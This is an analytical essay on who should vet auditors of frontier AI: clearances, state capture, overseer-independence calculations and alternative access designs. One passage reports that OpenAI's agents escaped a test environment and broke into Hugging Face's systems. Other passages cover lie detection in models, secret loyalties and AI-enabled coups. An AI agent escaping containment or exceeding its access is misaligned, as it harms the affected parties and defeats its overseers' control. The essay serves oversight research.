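Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would keep military capabilities from wide release, and they want the government to supervise any private research into weapons that could enable a coup. They therefore support a strong role for the state, but with several parts of the state checking one another and with outsiders involved.

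A universal clearance requirement would fit badly with this design. Members of Congress would keep their access, but allied officials would be largely ineligible. Auditors and academics would need the executive branch to judge them trustworthy, and its leaders might be the ones misusing the system.

Secrecy about how governments use AI makes harmful uses harder to notice. In The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, says the public wouldn't know if officials were using potentially harmful capabilities, because the framework and the government's evaluations are both secret. She offers no evidence that officials are misusing AI.

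Leaders could also abuse the safeguards. A commenter on an online post about the paper *AI-enabled coups* imagined a cynical world in which leaders respond to the threat of such coups by appointing their own allies to supervise AI companies. The commenter did not endorse this view, but government control of clearances would give leaders a convenient way to make those appointments.

### Securitisation and capture

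A government can gain this kind of control by treating more and more decisions about AI as matters of national security, even if it isn't planning a coup. Scholars call this securitisation. Officials present an issue as a threat urgent enough to justify exceptional measures, and a smaller group then makes the decisions with less public debate.

In RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, written after the export order of June 2026, Louise Marie Hurel argues that this is happening to frontier AI. She points to the classified threshold in Executive Order 14409 and to government testing bodies that have shifted emphasis from "safety" to "security". She writes that even private evaluators have begun leaning towards national security bodies to develop their methods alongside government institutes.

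Hurel expects access to become fragmented, because each company and government sets its own terms, and people outside the United States to be shut out. She also expects that the US government can "capture" companies, meaning it can shape what they sell. A company that negotiates alone has little power to refuse a request, especially if the Pentagon has just labelled it a supply-chain risk. It also has a reason to agree, since "trusted partner" status may help it win government contracts.

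Hurel is writing about AI developers, but her reasoning also applies to auditors. Suppose a small audit firm relies on a government laboratory for help with its tests for biological weapons. Its next audit could include a chapter on how the military uses the model. Nobody tells the firm to leave the chapter out, but it does so because the laboratory's help is hard to replace. Its staff may even come to believe that the subject was never part of their job.

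Hurel gives no example of an evaluator softening a finding, so the evidence for capture of this kind is weak. She also accepts that frontier AI deserves some attention from security officials and that vetting experts for certain kinds of access is reasonable. She objects to secret criteria and to the lack of recourse for people who are turned away. Publishing the vetting rules and allowing a proper appeal would address much of her objection.

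### The case for state vetting

If the state does not vet auditors, the developer usually decides who gets access. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if they didn't get the top grade. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access like an employee's. There are already disagreements over what those evaluators may publish. A government that could insist on an auditor the company disliked would remove one obvious source of bias.

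*Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 paper by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares auditing in nine industries and finds that governments tend to be more involved where the risks are severe and the information is sensitive, as in nuclear cybersecurity. Public bodies can get deeper access through clearances and legal mandates. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that governments take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internals, and leave many other audits to private firms under public supervision.

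Their study describes who does the auditing in each industry, but did not measure whose audits found more faults. A clearance rule alone would not solve the problem of developers choosing their own auditors, since a developer could still pick the most lenient of the cleared ones. Giving a public body the power to choose the auditor helps, and it could use that power with or without clearances. But such a body can also be too close to the industry. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* objected that a review process designed with the companies it reviews would not be independent.

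The argument from foreign interference is harder to answer. An auditor whose parents live under a hostile government may face pressure that no employment contract can relieve. Nobody can recall stolen weights, whereas a developer can correct a mistaken audit report the following month. The argument is strongest for auditors who can copy or alter weights, and much weaker for those who only read safety policies or interview staff. It also depends on theft being the worst outcome, but Forethought argues that coup leaders with powerful AI might hold power indefinitely, which would be just as hard to undo.

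Critics can be biased too. A campaigner who has spent years calling for a ban on a technology may read an ambiguous test as proof of danger without realising it. Kalkar and colleagues want neutrality to be an explicit requirement for evaluators, meaning that evaluators' values must not settle the findings in advance. They also cite a warning that current evaluators and developers' staff share friends, professional networks and ideas about risk, so an evaluator may miss the same things the company does.

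This is a good reason not to treat hostility to a company or a government as a qualification. But a clearance does not detect either kind of bias. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions and measures before they know the results, and document the work well enough for another auditor to check it. An enthusiast and a campaigner would then have to meet the same standard.

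Finally, a shared security culture might make companies more open. A security manager handing over a model without its safeguards may worry less if the visitor holds a Top Secret clearance and knows how to handle sensitive material. The company can also defend its decision to grant access more easily if something goes wrong. This is plausible, and a clearance could allow a small nonprofit with no reputation to examine the model instead of only reading a summary.

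But companies have other reasons to limit access. Hurel writes that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. They fear what the office might do with its findings, and better vetting of its staff would not change that. An auditor who shares a company's outlook may get more access partly because the company expects a less critical report.

### Five overseers under the same pressure

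An invented example shows why it matters whether overseers depend on the same government. Suppose five overseers have access to a developer, and each has a 0.6 probability of reporting serious wrongdoing. If they act independently, the chance that all five stay silent is 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent, so the chance that at least one reports is about 99 percent.

Now suppose all five need clearances from the same government, and official pressure silences all of them in 30 percent of cases. In the other 70 percent, they behave as before. The chance of at least one report falls to 0.7 × 0.99, or about 69 percent.

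If that pressure cannot reach one of the five, this person still has a 0.6 probability of reporting when the other four are silent. That adds 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percentage points, and brings the total to 87 percent.

The 30 percent figure is arbitrary, and the right one would depend on whom the report embarrasses. Pressure might be rare if the report embarrasses only a company that officials dislike, and close to certain if the officials themselves did wrong. The table shows the chance of at least one report at different levels of pressure.

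| Overseers | Pressure in 5% of cases | Pressure in 30% of cases | Pressure in 80% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cleared | 94% | 69% | 20% |
| Ten cleared | 95% | 70% | 20% |
| Four cleared, one beyond the pressure | 97% | 87% | 68% |
| Three cleared, two beyond the pressure | 98% | 94% | 87% |

Doubling the number of cleared overseers to ten barely raises the chance of a report, because the same pressure silences all of them. Replacing one cleared overseer with an outsider helps only a little when pressure is rare, but more than triples the chance of a report when pressure is common. Using only cleared overseers could be reasonable for a government that wants reliable warnings about companies, but not for a public that also wants warnings about its government.

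#### What the calculation leaves out

In the model, the outsider sees as much as everyone else. An outsider without a clearance may see less. If the outsider's chance of finding and reporting wrongdoing is only 0.3, the chance of at least one report in the 30 percent case falls from 87 percent to 78 percent. That is still better than with five cleared overseers, but half the benefit of including the outsider is lost.

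It also assumes that the developer isn't involved in the misuse. If the developer is helping officials misuse a model, an overseer who is beyond the government's reach but depends on the developer for income or access may be just as easy to silence. The outsider in the table would have to be independent of both the government and the developer.

Real pressure is seldom all or nothing. It may make overseers delay a report or soften its wording, and some people speak up because somebody tried to stop them. Even without pressure, five overseers who trained together and use the same tests may all miss the same fault. But officials who know they cannot silence one of the overseers may decide not to misbehave, and the calculation does not include this benefit.

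More overseers also produce more false alarms. If each of the five has a 5 percent chance of wrongly accusing an innocent developer, the chance of at least one false accusation is 23 percent. A report also has no effect unless somebody with the power to act reads it and believes it.

The most serious omission is the risk of leaks. Suppose each cleared overseer has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking something dangerous, and the uncleared outsider has a 2 percent chance. Five cleared overseers would have a 4.9 percent chance of at least one leak in a year. Replacing one with the outsider would raise that chance to 5.9 percent.

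The outsider adds 18 percentage points to the chance that wrongdoing is reported, but this matters only in years when there is wrongdoing to report, while the added one-point risk of a leak applies every year. If serious wrongdoing happens in 5 percent of years, then in about 0.9 percent of years the outsider would report something that nobody else would have reported. That is roughly the same as the added risk of a leak, so the choice would depend on whether a leak or a hidden abuse would do more harm. Keeping the outsider away from the weights would make a leak less damaging, but might also prevent the outsider from finding a secret loyalty trained into the model.

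## Ways to protect secrets without one government choosing the overseers

An auditor without a clearance poses less risk if the work gives them little to steal, so some designs limit what auditors can see or take away. Others still require auditors to be vetted, but don't leave the decision to one government. Developers and export officials already use some of these arrangements, but the ones that would make auditors most independent are mostly proposals.

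### Reduce what the auditor needs to see

Audits differ greatly in how much secret material they need. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated three kinds of audit, varying how far the auditor could see into a model, how many questions they could ask, and how large a program they could train to analyse the answers.

The auditor mainly needed data and computing power to measure whether a model treats two groups differently. The gap between the groups can range from 0 to 1. Asking the model more questions cut the average error in measuring that gap by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor's program was large enough. Seeing the model's internal calculations cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03.

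An auditor needed deeper access to catch a cheating developer. In this simulation, the developer sometimes passed off the model's response to one question as its response to another. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many questions they asked. The auditor did better when they could see the raw score behind each answer, and better still with some of the hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between question and answer.

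Goyal and colleagues also tried to detect lies by four language models, scoring the detectors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 replies and no access to hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 replies and access to the hidden layer nearest the output. Deeper layers added little for most models. A developer could therefore give overseers access to one hidden layer and keep the rest secret. But detectors that scored 0.99 on a familiar kind of lie averaged only 0.67 on new kinds.

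These results should encourage a foreign academic who wants to check a model for bias, but an auditor who suspects the developer of cheating will still need to see inside. The first two simulations used tiny models, and none of the three tested for dangerous abilities such as hacking.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access for tests of dangerous abilities.

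| Level | What the evaluator can do | What it helps to find | Use by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question the model, including versions without safety training, and read its reasoning | Obvious weaknesses | Common before release, but often for less than the recommended 20 working days |
| AL2 | Also train the model on new data and see the probability it gives each word | Hidden abilities and flaws in safeguards | Developers had offered parts of it |
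| AL3 | Also inspect and change internal calculations, and see detailed records of the training data | Dangerous behaviour that questioning misses | No outside evaluator had tried it on a model with secret weights |

Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now, using remote connections, nondisclosure agreements and protected hardware, none of which requires government clearance. Even at AL3, the weights could stay on the developer's servers while the evaluator works through an interface. A skilled attacker might still reconstruct parts of the model from what the interface returns.

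Some audits don't require access to the model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes audits of governance, which check, for example, who can stop a release and whether warnings reach the board. Auditors can do much of this work with policies, internal reports and interviews, so a clearance rule meant to protect the weights would exclude people from these audits for little benefit.

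### Control the access more than the person

It matters less who an auditor is if they can't take the weights out of the building. Hurel and colleagues graded seven kinds of access by risk and listed controls for each risk. They suggest logged sessions, expiring passwords and, to prevent theft, secure enclaves, which are protected areas of hardware where a tester can run tests on the weights without copying them. They would also limit each connection to the task at hand and look for suspicious patterns in an auditor's questions. The developer would run the technical controls and would still decide who gets access.

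They rate evaluation results as highly vulnerable to accidental exposure. They also see a high risk that logins to the computers running a model will be stolen, or that access will continue after the work ends. A background check would miss these risks, because even a loyal citizen can fall for a fake login page.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a nonprofit task force that includes security staff from AI developers, contains a control that would physically limit how much data anyone could send out of the machines that hold the weights. If the weights took up 2 terabytes and the limit were 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to send them out, even using the full limit every day.

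Such a limit would not stop someone from remembering a training method or planting a hidden behaviour in the model. The hardware also has weaknesses. Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of commercial AI chips do not design the chips' protections to withstand physical attack.

Auditors would lose some speed and privacy. The draft forbids live coding on the machines that hold the weights, so an auditor would have to submit each program for testing and approval before running it. The developer could learn from these programs what the auditor was looking for, as it could from a log of the auditor's questions. An independent custodian could reduce this problem by holding the logs and opening them only after signs of a leak.

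Hurel and colleagues would still screen evaluators' staff, and they also suggest tiers of access "depending on clearance or scope of evaluation". Because the tiers can depend on scope instead of clearance, a developer could set them by task and never ask about clearances.

### Screen for conduct instead of nationality

US arms-export rules already contain a test based mainly on what people do. Section 126.18 (eCFR, *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*) lets a foreign organisation with US approval to hold unclassified defence technology share it with employees of other nationalities without asking the State Department about each one.

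To do so, it can rely on a security clearance from its own country's government, or it can have employees sign a nondisclosure agreement and screen them for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, including China. These contacts include regular travel to such a country, business ties, a home or salary there, and continuing contact with its nationals. Nationality alone does not bar anyone, so a Chinese engineer with no remaining ties to China could pass, while a French engineer who spends every summer at a Beijing laboratory could fail.

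The rule was a compromise. An American aerospace firm wanted the State Department to drop the extra requirement for these employees, as it had before 1999, but the department refused, according to the Federal Register (2011).

Accepting another government's clearance may be the most useful feature for AI oversight. A similar rule for auditors could let British or French vetting replace an American investigation, so no single government would assess every auditor. The US would still have to approve the auditors' employer.

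The contact test would be harder for academics to pass, because research depends on foreign colleagues. It also covers "continued demonstrated allegiance" to a listed country, a phrase officials could interpret broadly. As written, the rule would not help an American nonprofit bring in a foreign auditor, because it applies only to regular employees of the foreign organisation and only to transfers that take place abroad.

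#### Technology control plans

Companies in the United States manage foreign employees' access through technology control plans, which are written procedures covering physical and computer security, staff screening, training and regular self-checks. Contributors to Just Security want AI developers to adopt these plans and vet people more strictly when their access is more sensitive. Most staff would only have their immigration status checked and their names compared against government lists. People who query unreleased models or run cyber evaluations would also answer questions about foreign contacts. Only the few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would have to meet something like the US clearance criteria.

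The grades of vetting proposed for employees could also apply to auditors. An auditor who read only safety policies would then face almost no questions, whatever they had written about the president.

A plan cannot replace an export licence where the law requires one. Exceptions let nationals of partner countries receive some controlled technology without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, and the policy under the arms rules is to refuse them licences. The contributors think developers might have to keep Chinese staff out of some weapons-related evaluations.

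#### The SL5 levels

Thiergart and colleagues propose that a company assign each post one of five sensitivity levels. Everyone would complete a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire. Staff at the third level and above would report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, which would be awkward for an auditor with several clients. The top two levels would add interviews with the person and their referees.

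Only people at the fifth and highest level could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. Others could enter under constant escort, so an auditor without that level could still work there while company staff watched.

The drafters acknowledge that private vetting is limited and that companies might need the government's help to resist the most capable foreign states. That help would give officials some influence again over who becomes an auditor.

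### Developers as gatekeepers

A company can run its own clearance system without involving the state. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes such systems for AI laboratories, along with security officers who know how clearance decisions work.

In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which Hurel and colleagues describe as a way to give approved cybersecurity researchers more permissive versions of its models. This avoids a government clearance, but OpenAI decides whom to trust. The scheme was built for defensive security work and does not cover other kinds of evaluation.

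Letting companies control access gives them leverage over researchers too. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven major developers and found that none fully protected outside research. It also reported that AI companies often suspend researchers who report flaws. Some of these policies may have changed since, but a researcher whose project depends on one company's permission has a clear reason to soften criticism of it.

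Even a trusted investigator may have to accept narrow terms. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked under limits that a security clearance would not have lifted: they had to keep to seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from the report.

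An industry body, rather than a single company, could decide who gets access. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, outline a consortium that would certify developers' security, with committees for standards, compliance and disputes. They expect it to set weaker requirements than a government regulator would, because companies could refuse to join. If the consortium also vetted auditors, it might favour lenient ones for the same reason.

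### A vetting body outside the executive

A body independent of both the president and the developers could approve AI auditors with less pressure from either side. This is only a proposal. Both parties in Congress, a court and a scientific society might each appoint some of the members. The body would publish its criteria, which could include technical skill, financial independence and the ability to keep secrets. It would decide on each application within 30 days, give written reasons, and have different members hear appeals.

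Only this body could withdraw an auditor's approval, and the auditor would keep working during a dispute unless there was evidence of immediate danger. A developer might have a limited right to reject named auditors, as states can reject individual nuclear inspectors.

In Canada, people who lose a government job or contract because officials refused them a clearance can complain to an independent body, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency. It can examine classified evidence, but its recommendations do not bind the government.

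An American body of this kind could probably have more power over company secrets than over government ones. Congress could require developers to accept the body's decisions about access to model weights. For classified information, a president would probably cite *Egan* and claim final authority over who sees it.

The body would also need intelligence records to spot a foreign agent, and only the government has those. Agencies could submit evidence about an applicant, and a lawyer with a clearance could challenge any evidence the applicant wasn't allowed to see. The body could publish how often agencies objected and how often it agreed, so that outsiders would notice if it never overruled an agency. If it did overrule agencies, it would sometimes approve someone whom an agency distrusted for good reasons that the agency couldn't prove.

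### Access by office and mixed teams

A law could give the holder of a particular post access to secrets without a clearance, as members of Congress already have. For example, it could create a chief AI auditor at Congress's audit office, with a fixed term and a right to see government test results. No security office could remove the auditor over a critical report. But this would protect very few people and would depend heavily on who appointed them. Such access also does not guarantee openness, as Senator Wyden's long silence about the phone records programme shows.

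A team of cleared and uncleared members could include many more people. The cleared members would verify the secret facts, and the uncleared members would set the questions and judge the methods.

Suppose a team is checking a classified test of a model's hacking skills. Before anyone opens the file, an uncleared statistician asks how many tasks there are and how often two graders disagreed about a result. A cleared colleague reports that the graders disagreed on nine of the 40 tasks. The statistician can object that a disagreement rate of 22.5 percent makes the scores unreliable, without seeing a task. She could also write practice tasks with known answers to check how accurately the cleared members grade.

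Britain and Norway developed a device to help nuclear disarmament inspectors confirm that a container held a nuclear weapon. The device measured radiation but showed inspectors only a red or green light, so people from a country without nuclear weapons could take part without learning how to build one. In a 2009 exercise the two countries swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed country, and used radioactive cobalt in place of a warhead.

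An agency could defeat a mixed team by classifying the summary figures as well as the tasks, so the team would need a written agreement in advance on what its cleared members could pass on. Those members could still lose their clearances. A long series of harmless-looking answers might together reveal a secret, so somebody would have to limit the questions.

### A protected right to dissent

A team that must produce a single agreed report can hide disagreements among its members. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets its staff formally file a "differing professional opinion", which a panel reviews. An AI audit contract could go further and require every dissent to be published alongside the main report. Government reviewers could remove secrets from a dissent, but they could not conceal that it existed.

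Stanford HAI proposes a safe harbour for researchers outside any formal audit, in which a developer promises not to ban or sue them for good-faith testing. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter supporting the idea in 2024. The safe harbour would protect researchers from the company but not from prosecution for revealing classified information. Mitch and colleagues include whistleblower protection in their design for a government-enforced security regime, but do not list it for the voluntary regimes.

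### The designs compared

The third column shows which of the three problems with clearances (selection, leverage and mismatch) each design eases.

| Design | Who controls access | What it eases | Main security cost | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits that need fewer secrets | The developer | Selection | Rivals can learn from a model's answers | Yes, evaluators already test models remotely |
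| Enclaves, logs and expiring logins | The developer | Selection | Hardware flaws, and ideas that people remember | In other industries; deep access to secret AI models was untested in January 2026 |
| Screening for foreign contacts | The employer, under government rules | Selection by nationality | People can hide contacts | Yes, for defence technology |
| SL5 levels | The developer | Leverage by the state, but not by the company | No intelligence records | Draft standard |
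| Trusted Access for Cyber | OpenAI | Leverage by the state, but not by the company | OpenAI may trust the wrong person | Yes, for defensive research |
| Independent vetting body | Members from several institutions | All three | It may approve someone an agency rightly distrusts | Proposal; Canada has an advisory version for complaints |
| Access by office | Voters, or whoever fills the post | Leverage | No background check | Yes, for members of Congress |
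| Mixed team | The government, for cleared members only | Selection and mismatch | Answers may add up to a secret | Proposal for AI; a nuclear exercise used a similar idea |
| Right to dissent | No change | Leverage | A dissent may hint at a secret | Yes, inside a nuclear regulator |

### A foreign critic checks a cyber evaluation

An American audit nonprofit might ask a Dutch professor of computer security to check a developer's claim that its unreleased model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. Suppose she works in the Netherlands and has written several articles attacking American AI policy. If the work required a US clearance, her citizenship would disqualify her regardless of what she had written.

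A reviewer could begin with the developer's test plan and results, which might be enough to show that the developer's evidence is weak without using the model. For example, she might find that the model got only one try at each task. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts will usually fail a single try, but it has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries.

To find out what the model can do, she would need to question a version without safeguards (AL1) and perhaps train it further on hacking tasks (AL2). The developer could give her a remote connection, log her sessions and end her access after 20 working days. The developer would also have to check whether the model's answers could include export-controlled technology. An exception might cover her because the Netherlands is a partner country, while a Chinese professor would be more likely to need a licence.

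A contact-based check would cover a researcher's travel and any co-authors in China, but not her articles. If the developer controlled access, it might still turn her away to avoid annoying the White House, and it would not have to tell her why. An independent vetting body would have to give her written reasons and let her appeal.

If the developer had also relied on the NSA's classified benchmark, none of these designs would let her read it. In a mixed team, she could have a cleared colleague report how many attempts the model got at each task. If the team then endorsed the developer's claim and she disagreed, a right to dissent would let her publish her objection.

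Another export order like the one in June 2026 could suddenly cut off her access to the model, even if an independent body had approved her, because that approval would not be an export licence. She could still criticise the test plan and set questions for her American colleagues, as long as their answers contained no controlled technology.
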